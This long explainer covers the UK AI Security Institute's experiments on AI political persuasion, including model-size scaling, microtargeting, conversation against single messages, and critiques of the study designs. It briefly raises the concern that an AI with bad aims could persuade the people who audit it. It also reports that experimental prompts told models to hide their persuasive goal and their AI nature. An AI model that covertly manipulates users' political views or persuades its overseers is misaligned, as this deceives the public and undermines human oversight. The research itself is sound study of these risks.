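# The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on political persuasion by AI

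## The institute, and how a survey experiment measures persuasion

The UK AI Security Institute is a British government research organisation that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Since December 2024 its researchers, together with academics at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, have run a series of randomised experiments on political persuasion. In most of them, a British adult states an opinion on a public policy, chats by text with an AI system instructed to change that opinion, and then states the opinion again. Tens of thousands of people have taken part. The researchers measure how far opinions move and which features of the AI system make them move further. In the later experiments they also compare AI with skilled human persuaders and check whether people's behaviour changes as well as their stated opinions.

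The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. In that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers tied the name to threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A programme on how chatbots change political opinions fits a little awkwardly with that promise. But Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and spoke of people who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life".

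Persuasion remained a research topic after the AI Security Institute took its new name. *Our Research Agenda* lists "Human Influence" as one of six risk areas, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and societal resilience. The Human Influence team is older than the new name, since the institute's blog carries a Human Influence study from September 2024 on whether people want AI to be more human-like. A 2026 job advertisement, *Research Assistant*, describes a broad remit that includes persuasion, deception, advice-giving and emotional relationships with chatbots.

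The institute studies risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Its stated worry about persuasion is that AI could manipulate large groups of people and so cause social instability. This was more a worry about the future than a response to known attacks. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reported little evidence of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale. Six months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cited reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. The government also funded the largest of the studies through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change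 political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025).

### The fears behind the experiments

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made the best-known statement of the fear in a social media post on 25 October 2023. He predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and said this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

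The prediction is hard to test because Altman did not say whose persuasion AI would exceed (a random stranger's or the best living campaigner's), on what subject, or whether in writing or in speech. Kobi Hackenburg, who leads the institute's research on AI persuasion, complains in the Falling Walls interview *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that claims of superhuman persuasion had always lacked a rigorous contest between AI and skilled, motivated humans. Altman has since shifted his emphasis. In the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover. The institute's persuasion experiments all study deliberate persuasion, since the researchers instruct the model to persuade. Testing whether a chatbot shifts its users' politics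 without being asked to would require a different experiment.

More specific fears shaped the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. If bigger models persuade better, influence would collect in the hands of the few companies and states that can build or rent the biggest. If instead cheap extra training can turn a small, freely available model into a strong persuader, almost anyone with a decent laptop could have one, including people who want to stir up unrest in a rival country. A government deciding whom to watch needs to know which is closer to the truth. Another worry was that AI would persuade by exploiting personal data about each listener or by saying false things.

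The 2026 work with human experts added the possibility that campaigns with the best AI could beat rivals with a stronger case or more talented advocates. It also raised a concern from AI safety research that an AI system with bad aims could persuade the people who audit it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk by a member of the Human Influence team, gave this as a main reason to study the subject. In many scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the system at some point gets a person to do something.

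### Language models and how companies train them

A language model is an AI system trained on text that writes replies to the text it receives. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct predictions slightly more likely. The resulting base model writes fluently and has picked up many facts and errors from its training text, but it is poor at conversation because it has only learned to continue text.

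When the researchers ask whether larger models persuade better, they measure size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. The smallest model in the conversation experiments, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and learned from 2.4 trillion fragments, which comes to about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Llama3-405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵, some five thousand times as many.

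Post-training is any training after that point that shapes the model's behaviour. A simple version uses example conversations to teach a base model to answer questions and take turns. Hackenburg and colleagues did this to their freely available models with 100,000 examples. The companies behind the best-known chatbots do far more post-training and mostly don't publish the details. Post-training can also target persuasion, for instance by training the model to imitate conversations that changed people's minds, or by having a second model pick the most promising of several draft replies. Two models with the same training compute can therefore behave quite differently.

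A prompt is a written instruction that the model receives at the start of a conversation, and it does not change the model's parameters. In the conversation experiments, the prompt named a policy and included instructions to win the user's support for it without revealing that goal.

### The survey experiment, step by step

One of the issues in the first conversation experiment was whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if the costs of food, fuel and housing rise. Participants, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100: whether they opposed or supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers subtracted the second answer from 100, so that a high number always meant support for the policy, and averaged the three. Someone who answered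 40, 70 and 35 would have a rating of (40 + 30 + 35) / 3 = 35, which is mild opposition.

Software then randomly assigns this person either to meet a persuader or to join the control group, which receives no persuasion. Random assignment matters because people who would choose to argue about net zero with a chatbot probably differ from people who would not. They may care more about politics, or be more or less stubborn. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age and party, and also in traits that nobody measured.

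In the conversation that follows, the model argues for the policy with the persuasion group. Most of the control group also chats with a model, but about a harmless topic (dogs, cats, working from home, paper books or iPhones). Researchers call this an active control. Both groups spend time typing to a machine, so any effect of that on mood or patience is the same for both, and the difference between them is the political argument.

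Afterwards everyone answers the three questions again. The persuasive effect is the persuasion group's average second rating minus the control group's.

It might seem simpler to skip the control group and subtract each person's first rating from the second. The trouble is that ratings drift without any persuasion. Before the conversation participants have to write down their reasons, and that alone can change a mind. A person who dragged the slider carelessly the first time will tend to land somewhere more typical the second. Some may also suspect that the researchers hope to see movement, and oblige. (A control group deals with this last problem only in part, since people who have just sat through a sales pitch can guess what the study is about more easily than people who have chatted about cats.)

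Gausen defines influence as getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. Researchers cannot observe what a single person would otherwise have done, believed or felt, but a control group lets them estimate this on average for a group. Companies can repeat cheaper tests with every new model, such as checking whether it refuses to write propaganda or having it argue with a simulated user. These tests show what the model writes, but whether the writing changes anyone's mind depends on the reader. Gausen regards randomised trials with people as the gold standard for measuring that effect.

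### A worked example

Suppose 200 people take part, 100 in each group, and both groups start with an average rating of 45. After the chats, the control group averages 47 and the persuasion group averages 57. The persuasion group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, so the persuasive effect is 57 − 47 = 10 points.

How far can one trust the 10? Another draw of 200 people would have given a somewhat different number. The size of that wobble depends on how widely opinions vary and how many people take part. Say the ratings in each group have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25 points. The standard error of the effect is then

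√(25²/100 + 25²/100) ≈ 3.5 points,

and the usual 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors either side, here from 3 to 17. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. This small experiment therefore gives good evidence that the conversation did something and a very rough idea of how much.

With 1,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks from 7 points to about 2.2. That is small enough to show that a persuader works, but too large to distinguish two persuaders whose effects differ by only 1.5 points. With 10,000 people per group, the margin would fall to 0.7. Researchers can also reduce the margin by using the first ratings. Much of the spread in the second ratings comes from disagreements people had at the start, and the researchers can remove that part statistically. If the first ratings account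 for three quarters of the variance in the second, the margin halves, as it would with a sample four times as large. Even so, these studies have to be big because they compare many models and instructions whose effects differ by only a point or two. Researchers in this field have long had to think about sample size because ordinary campaign messages move opinion so little.

The effect of 10 in this example means that the average rating is 10 points higher on a scale of 100. The papers give such effects in percentage points, which can be misread as 10 people in every 100 changing sides. The number of people who crossed from opposing the policy (below 50) to supporting it (above 50) depends on people's initial ratings and on whose ratings changed. Here are three invented groups of 100 people, each with an average of 47 without persuasion and 57 with it.

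| Group | Ratings without persuasion | Ratings with persuasion | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 people at 22, 50 at 72 | 50 at 32, 50 at 82 | 0 |
| B | 50 people at 22, 50 at 72 | 25 at 22, 25 at 62, 50 at 72 | 25 |
| C | 25 people at 20, 50 at 45, 25 at 78 | 25 at 30, 50 at 55, 25 at 88 | 50 |

The persuasive effect is 10 points in all three groups. In group A, everyone moves 10 points, but nobody changes sides because the opponents started too far from the midpoint. In group B, 25 opponents move 40 points each and the other three quarters of the group do not move. In group C, many people start just short of the midpoint, so a 10-point shift takes half the group across it.

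Studies sometimes give both numbers. In the 2026 experiments with human experts, AI's average effect on opinion was about 14 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that, in the same conversations, 48% of the people who at first opposed the stance ended up supporting it. The 48% leaves out everyone who began neutral or in favour, and it includes any opponents who would have switched sides anyway after a chat about something else, so it is not a persuasive effect in the sense above. When the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, one percentage point does mean one person in every hundred.

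### The experiments in order

- **2024:** An Oxford experiment on single written messages, with and without tailoring to the reader.
- **June 2024:** Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, compare single messages from 24 models of different sizes, with 25,982 participants.
- **December 2024 to May 2025:** Three conversation experiments with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants.
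- **April 2026:** Experiments on whether AI can move people to sign petitions and give money.
- **June 2026:** AI against ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers.
- **September 2026:** A follow-up survey of the people who took part in the contests with human persuaders.
- **November 2026:** An eight-week field experiment by researchers outside the institute.

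## 2024: model size and personal targeting in single written messages

Before the institute's conversation experiments, Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin studied whether bigger language models write more persuasive messages. They worked with colleagues mainly at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. The researchers acknowledged partial support from the AI Safety Institute, among other funders, but the study was not the institute's own. Hackenburg and Tappin later led the institute's experiments as joint lead authors on *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*.

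### Twenty-four models and 720 messages

Between 9 April and 17 May 2024, the researchers recruited 25,982 American adults through Prolific and assigned each one of ten policy positions. The positions came from both sides of American politics and included requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and letting felons keep the right to vote. Three quarters of the participants read a single message of about 200 words from one of 24 language models. One in twenty read a message written by people, and one in five read nothing and formed the control group. All participants then answered four questions about the policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

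Unlike in the later experiments, participants gave no rating at the start. The researchers compared the groups' final average ratings and adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge to reduce noise. This is less precise than adjusting for an initial rating.

The researchers measured a model's size by its number of parameters. They also tried the amount of training text, which predicted persuasiveness far less well. Anyone can download 22 of the models, which range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, were leading commercial models at the time. Neither company discloses its model's size, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, a deliberately low guess.

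To keep post-training constant, the researchers started from the base version of every open model and fine-tuned each on the same 10,000 examples of instructions paired with good answers. They removed examples in which the answer was a refusal or mentioned being an AI, and they did not select examples for persuasiveness. In a pilot with 2,325 people, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned this way persuaded about as well as the version that Meta, its developer, had post-trained much more extensively.

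Each model then wrote three messages on each of the ten issues, for a total of 720. The instructions were simply to write an argument of around 200 words that would persuade someone to agree.

### What ten times the parameters adds

A message from a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count. If N is the number of parameters in billions, the fitted line is approximately

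effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9).

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10, where ln 10 ≈ 2.30), and doubling it adds about 0.9. The 95% interval for the 1.26 coefficient is 0.65 to 1.87, so a tenfold increase could add from 1.5 to 4.3 points.

Returns diminish because each tenfold increase in model size adds the same 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion takes 63 billion more, but the next 2.9 points require going from 70 billion to 700 billion, which takes 630 billion more. Each billion parameters in that second step adds a tenth as much persuasion on average, and training the 700-billion-parameter model takes ten times as much computing as training the 70-billion-parameter model on the same text.

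The results also varied a good deal between issues. Messages about affirmative action had little effect on people's views, and larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Messages about private healthcare for veterans had much bigger effects, which increased faster with model size.

Hackenburg and colleagues described the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than models at least ten times smaller. That understates the difference on the fitted line, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. But direct comparisons also supported their description. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, did about as well as the two commercial models, and no model did significantly better than the human-written messages.

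I would not lean hard on those comparisons.

The assignment rules gave each of the 14 smallest models only about 350 readers. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier worked example, the margin of error on each of these models' averages is nearly 3 points either way. With so few readers, a fairly large difference could exist without being statistically significant. The trend across all 24 models is better evidence, and it shows that persuasiveness rises steadily with model size but that further gains become very expensive.

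### Coherence, and the argument for a ceiling

On the fitted logarithmic curve, persuasiveness rises more and more slowly with model size but has no upper limit, because every further tenfold increase in size adds the same 2.9 points. The June 2024 preprint nevertheless concluded that static messages might face an "imminent ceiling", an argument that depended on why the larger models had done better.

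The researchers gave each message a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the correct side. Two of them scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4's scores matched theirs 96% of the time, so the researchers used GPT-4 to score the full set. They also measured length, variety of vocabulary, reading level, and moral and emotional language.

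Only task completion predicted how persuasive a model was. Models that averaged 2 or less on it had no estimated effect on opinion, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and once the researchers adjusted for the score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The simplest explanation is that small models are less persuasive because they sometimes write nonsense, go off topic or argue for the wrong side. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo had perfect scores, so a larger model could not become more persuasive by scoring higher.

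This is a plausible explanation of why very small models fail, but it is weaker as a forecast. The researchers did not randomly assign coherence to messages or plan the analysis in advance. Task completion may correlate with another quality that they did not measure, such as the number of facts in a message. The score also has a maximum of 3, which a dull but competent argument and a brilliant one both receive, so it cannot show whether models have room to improve beyond competence.

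The study appeared in *PNAS* in March 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a title that dropped the phrase "log scaling law". This version added a more direct test of the ceiling by fitting several kinds of curve to the data. A log-logistic curve, which levels off, fit best. It predicts a gain over a 300-billion-parameter model of less than 1 point at 3 trillion parameters and 1.25 points at 30 trillion. The original logarithmic line would predict gains of about 2.9 and 5.8 points. A power law, which was also tested, would allow perhaps 5 points, and the researchers note that the difference between 1 point and 5 could matter a lot in an election.

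The evidence for diminishing returns is good, but there is little evidence that persuasion will soon stop improving. The levelling curve fit only slightly better than the logarithmic one. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the levelling curve's average error was 1.40, against 1.47 for the logarithmic curve. Their planned analysis also found no evidence of a bend in the line. Above 72 billion parameters, the only data come from two commercial models of unknown size, whose post-training differed from that of the other models.

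The published wording is more careful than the preprint's. Hackenburg and colleagues first wrote that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages, then changed this to "may not much increase". They also replaced the "imminent ceiling" with an "effective ceiling" that researchers "may soon reach".

In both versions, the researchers cautioned that they had not tried to train any model to persuade, and that a model with such training might exceed their estimated ceiling of about 12 points. The institute's later conversation experiments examined this possibility and found that differences in post-training could matter more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

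The models are also old by now. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the comparison stopped at models from early 2024 and used one message per person. In August 2025 they had Americans either chat with one of four newer models or watch a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chats raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. This suggests that newer models persuade better in conversation, but it doesn't show whether they also write better 200-word messages.

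### Messages tailored to the reader

Small gains from model size would matter less if a model could make up for them by tailoring its messages to each reader. The fear of such targeting goes back at least to Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that used Facebook data to target advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive, using GPT-4, then the strongest model available to the public.

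In July 2023, 8,587 Americans entered up to ten facts about themselves in a web application: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. For most participants, the application inserted one, three, five, seven or nine of these facts into GPT-4's prompt, and the model wrote a tailored message of about 200 words in real time. The prompt instructed the model to hide the tailoring and the fact that it was an AI. A second group read a generic message that GPT-4 wrote without personal data. A third read a message tailored to false attributes, so a young Democrat might get an argument meant for an elderly Republican. The control group read no message.

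Persuasive effects, in percentage points:

| Issue | Generic message | Correctly tailored | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages were 1.4 points less persuasive than the generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The p-value was 0.226, so if tailoring made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time.) That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. The result is therefore consistent with a small benefit from tailoring, but not a large one, at least with GPT-4 and this prompt.

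Using more facts about the reader did not make messages more persuasive either. Each additional fact changed the effect by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and no single attribute was more useful than the others. However, people aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did.

Falsely tailored messages had only half the effect of generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that correct tailoring may have failed because the best argument for a policy is much the same for everybody, so tailoring replaces a strong general argument with a weaker specific one. Or GPT-4 may have misrepresented what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. In that case, tailoring might work better with a model that represents its readers more accurately.

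The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected in a published letter that GPT-4 had hardly tailored the messages, and that demographic facts are a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first point. Readers of tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely to say that the text would appeal to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. On the second point, they replied that party, age, race and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have this information. They restated their conclusion narrowly, saying that tailoring with current models does not guarantee a gain and may need richer data than many people had expected.

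Other studies did find an advantage for personal targeting. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile, across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported an advantage for political advertisements that matched the reader's personality. According to a review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), that advantage was in how persuasive people judged the advertisements to be. People can judge a message persuasive without changing their minds, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had measured opinions directly.

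Later results mostly point to small or unreliable gains from personalisation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The institute's conversation experiments put the average benefit of personalisation below half a point. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that tailoring charity appeals raised donations in one study but not in another, and that falsely tailored appeals did worse in both. A campaign with unreliable data about its voters might do better to send everyone the same message.

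### What single messages left untested

Someone reading a 200-word message cannot reply, so the model has to predict the reader's likely objections from their age and party. In a conversation, the reader could state those objections in response to a question. Hackenburg and colleagues thought that larger models might have persuasive abilities that cannot be used in such a short text, and that personal data might be more useful in a dialogue.

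Researchers also did not know whether dialogue was more persuasive than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found that interactive chats were not clearly better than one generic message. But in the institute's experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion about 3 points further than a static message from the same model.

The 2024 experiments also used simple prompts, so they could not show whether some ways of arguing work better than others. The researchers asked participants for their opinions right after they read the messages, so they could not tell whether the changes lasted or whether anybody acted on them.

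## December 2024 to May 2025: the design of the conversation experiments, and objections to it

Hackenburg and colleagues next ran three studies in which British adults recruited through Prolific discussed a political issue with a language model. They published the studies together in *Science*.

| Study | Dates | Participants | Models | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 4 December 2024 to 12 January 2025 | 29,560 | 13 | 10 in the first conversation, 697 others in the second |
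| Study 2 | 7 March to 10 April 2025 | 27,605 | 5 | 697 |
| Study 3 | 17 April to 9 May 2025 | 19,812 | 4 | 697 |

The studies used 19 models, some of them more than once. In the first conversation of Study 1, participants talked with one of 13 models, most of them freely available. In the second, the persuader was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, because the researchers wanted many conversations to train better persuaders on. Study 2 tested those persuaders. Study 3 compared leading commercial models of spring 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI.

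Before talking to a model, all participants took a short writing test in which they said what one thing they would change about the world and why. GPT-4 screened out incoherent answers. In the researchers' examples, "i love dogs and cats" fails, but a hope that everyone gets poorer passes. Participants then gave their first rating of the policy and explained it in their own words.

Next, software made a series of random draws. In the first conversation of Study 1, 75% of participants got a persuasive conversation, 5% got a persuasive message of 200 words, and 20% went to the control group. Further draws determined which model was used, then whether it would be given the participant's first rating and reasons, and finally which of eight sets of instructions it would get, such as telling stories or presenting many facts. Because the draws were independent, the researchers could compare all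 the storytelling conversations with all the fact-heavy ones, whichever model was used. They could therefore study several questions in one experiment without a separate sample for every combination.

Participants could end the persuasive conversations after two turns or continue for up to ten. Although they earned a fixed fee, the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

In the first conversation of Study 1, about a fifth of the control group read a non-political message instead of chatting about a harmless topic. The rest sent 6.8 messages on average, against 6.9 in the persuasion group, so the two groups put in similar effort. In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers cut the control group to 5% of the sample, leaving 1,415 and 1,052 people in it. They measured every model's effect in a study against the same control average. If chance pushed that average up by half a point,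 all the models would look half a point weaker, but the gaps between them would stay the same.

### What the 76,977 participants are

Both the preprint and the version in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), report 76,977 participants, the sum of the samples in the three studies (29,560 + 27,605 + 19,812). This total counts people once for each study they joined, and many joined more than one. According to their Prolific account numbers, 42,357 different people took part, which is why some later accounts of the research give a figure of about 42,000.

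*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, described the sample as "more than 77,000 surveys". The actual number is slightly below 77,000, but "surveys" is a better word than "participants". There were more conversations than surveys because nearly everyone in Study 1 had two. The condition counts therefore add up to about 105,500 pairs of ratings, about 91,800 of them from persuasive conversations.

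Repeat participation does little harm to the statistics, because the researchers compared people within each study and assigned everyone afresh each time. But assuming that nobody took part twice in the same study, about 12,800 of the 47,400 places in Studies 2 and 3 went to newcomers, and the other 73% went to people who had already taken part in an earlier study. Each study ended with a debrief explaining that the researchers wanted to see whether AI could change political views, so most people in the later studies had already had a chance to learn the purpose.

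### Where the 707 issues came from

The ten issues in the first conversation came from surveys by the polling company YouGov. The researchers looked for a spread of policy areas, a balance of left and right, and moderate public support, so that opinion had room to move. Four of the ten positions lean Labour, such as ending tax breaks for private schools, and four lean Conservative, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. The other two, on high-speed rail and on building houses on low-quality green belt, lean neither way.

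For the longer list, the researchers collected all 611 topics on YouGov's website. GPT-4o removed those that were irrelevant to current British politics, made sense only in Britain, or referred to individual people, which left 384. The researchers then chose 15 policy areas, and GPT-4o divided each into six sub-topics and wrote four positions on each sub-topic, two liberal and two conservative. That added 15 × 6 × 4 = 360 positions, for a total of 744. After the researchers removed the unclear, unsuitable and awkward ones, 697 remained.

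Of the 697 positions, 49% lean Labour and 31% lean Conservative, so Hackenburg and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the set politically balanced. This imbalance should not bias the estimates much, because the control group rated positions from the same list.

### The average effect, and conversation against a single message

On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the average was 15.2 points. Supporters had less room to move, although the prompt told the model to make them agree even more strongly.

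The 9.4 figure excludes the first conversation of Study 1, which used the ten separate issues. It is an average across the models and instructions the researchers chose to test, so a different selection could give a different figure. Nearly half of the conversations behind it were with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and almost a third were with versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some of the instructions made the models less persuasive. A campaign would pick the most persuasive combination of model and instructions it could find, and it would now have newer models to choose from.

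Studies 1 and 3 also tested whether a conversation persuades better than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4o, the message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and the conversation moved it 2.94 points more (95% interval 1.45 to 4.43). With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved it 3.60 points more (2.55 to 4.65), a relative gain of 52%. Hackenburg and colleagues put the relative gain for GPT-4o at 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

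These results are much clearer than those of the smaller experiment by Argyle and her colleagues, which found no clear advantage for interactive chats. If anything, they understate the advantage of conversation, because the figures average over all eight sets of instructions, including the unhelpful ones.

It is less clear why conversation did better. A participant who chatted for nine minutes usually read far more than 200 words and saw more arguments. The advantage may come from the exchange, in which the model can answer a person's objections, or from the extra material. To separate the two, researchers could show another person's conversation to some participants, who would read just as much but couldn't reply. The advantage was also short-lived. A month later, the effect of GPT-4o's conversations was 3.2 points and that of its messages was 3.0.

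### Paid volunteers in one country

The first limitation Hackenburg and colleagues list is that people who answer surveys for money are not a random sample of Britain. They reweighted the data to match the 2021 census on age, sex and education, and the main results hardly changed. They also cite earlier research in which the effects of messages on online workers correlated strongly with the effects on nationally representative samples. From this they conclude that the ranking of models and instructions probably carries over to the public, even if the absolute sizes of the effects do not.

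That position is reasonable, and it implies that the study's comparisons are more reliable than the 9.4 figure. Census weights can correct only for traits that the researchers measured and used. They cannot add people who would never join a survey website or who failed the writing test. People who find it tedious to type paragraphs to a stranger are missing from the sample whatever their age and education, and they may be harder to persuade.

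Payment also gives participants a reason to stay attentive. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, argues that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies because people outside a survey don't have to sit through a chatbot's political pitch. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call this a critical bottleneck. But Velez adds that such experiments might also understate the risk, because people may trust a chatbot that they use every day and that remembers earlier conversations more than an unfamiliar one in a survey.

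The restriction to one country is less worrying because GPT-4o had removed topics that made sense only in Britain, so most of the positions could come up in other rich democracies. Argyle compares the results with a companion study by Lin and colleagues, who tested AI persuasion in the United States, Canada and Poland. Both teams found that the best models moved views on a specific issue by roughly 10 points. This agreement is encouraging but limited, since Lin and colleagues' evidence on issues comes from about 500 Americans and a single local ballot measure. The evidence doesn't cover countries with a controlled press or languages in which the models write less well.

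### Answers given to please the researchers

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a study is for and give the answers they think the researchers want. An active control group removes only part of this effect, and the researchers did not test directly for the rest. They could have done so by telling a random half of the participants which result they expected. If many participants were trying to please the researchers, that half would have changed their answers more.

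There is some indirect evidence, however, that a wish to please did not produce much of the effect. If it had, one might expect the effect to grow once most participants had already been through a debrief. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was used in all three studies, and its effect barely changed, from 8.4 points in Study 1 to 8.5 in Study 2 and 8.6 in Study 3. This is only suggestive, because the list of issues changed after the first conversation, and knowing the purpose may have made some people more cooperative and others more stubborn.

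A demand effect also doesn't easily explain why some models persuaded more than others. Everyone in the persuasion group heard an argument for the policy, so participants' wish to please the researchers should raise all the models' scores by a similar amount. Yet in Study 3 the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion about 3 points further than the August 2024 version. A more persuasive model might conceivably make the study's purpose more obvious, but that seems a strained explanation for a gap of this size.

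Demand effects probably do not account for most of the 9.4 points, and two further findings support this view. Part of the effect was still there a month later, when politeness towards a chatbot should have worn off. The institute's later study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), measured actions as well as answers on a slider. Demand effects may still account for a point or two, but the design provides no way to measure how much.

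### Easy issues and a missing opponent

The researchers picked issues with moderate support, which may be the opinions that are easiest to move. They did this because if the average rating is already 90, even a brilliant argument can add no more than 10 points, and the results would understate how persuasive it was.

The objection applies mainly to the first ten issues, since moderate support was not among the criteria for the other 697. Results on the two lists were very similar. Among people who also answered the follow-up a month later, GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 points on the ten issues and 9.0 on the longer list. Average support without persuasion was only slightly higher on the longer list, at about 61, compared with about 57 on the ten issues. These averages are calculated by subtracting the persuasive effect from the final ratings.

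A more serious limit is that all the questions on both lists concern policies. GPT-4o had deleted any topic that referred to a particular person, but in an election people choose between parties and candidates. Argyle points out that party loyalty, vote choice and highly moralised issues often resist change, while views on less prominent policies are more flexible. Lin and colleagues tested this by having AI try to persuade more than 5,800 people about candidates for president or prime minister. The effects were less consistent than on issues and several points smaller on average. The model improved opinions of a national candidate only among people who had opposed that candidate at the start. It did worst in the United States, where opinion is most polarised.

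Argyle concludes from the two studies that AI is a "very good, but likely not superhuman" persuader on the average political issue. That fits the evidence from 2025, but neither study compared AI with human persuaders, so "likely not superhuman" was an informed guess. The institute ran that comparison a year later.

Participants also heard only one side. They could argue back, but they were amateurs facing a model with a ready answer to most objections, and they had no second model to help them. In a real campaign the other side replies, often with the same technology. Hackenburg and colleagues do not list the lack of an opposing persuader among their limitations, and none of the three studies tested what happens when two persuaders compete.

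The answer matters a good deal for how to read the 9.4 figure. Suppose one campaign's model moves people 10 points towards a policy, a rival's moves them 8 points away, and the two effects add. Someone who talks to both ends up 2 points more in favour of the policy. Under open competition, the differences between persuaders and in how many people each side reaches would therefore matter more than the average effect. But the effects may not add. People might trust whichever model they meet first, or talk only to the one on their own side. If they talk only to their own side's model, the one-sided experiment is quite a good model of real life.

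### People who left early

Some participants left after the software assigned them to a group but before they gave a second rating. The share was 3.5% in the first conversation of Study 1, 1.7% in the second, 2.7% in Study 2 and 3.2% in Study 3. Even small losses like these can bias a randomised experiment. If people annoyed by a persuader close the window, the results from those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it is.

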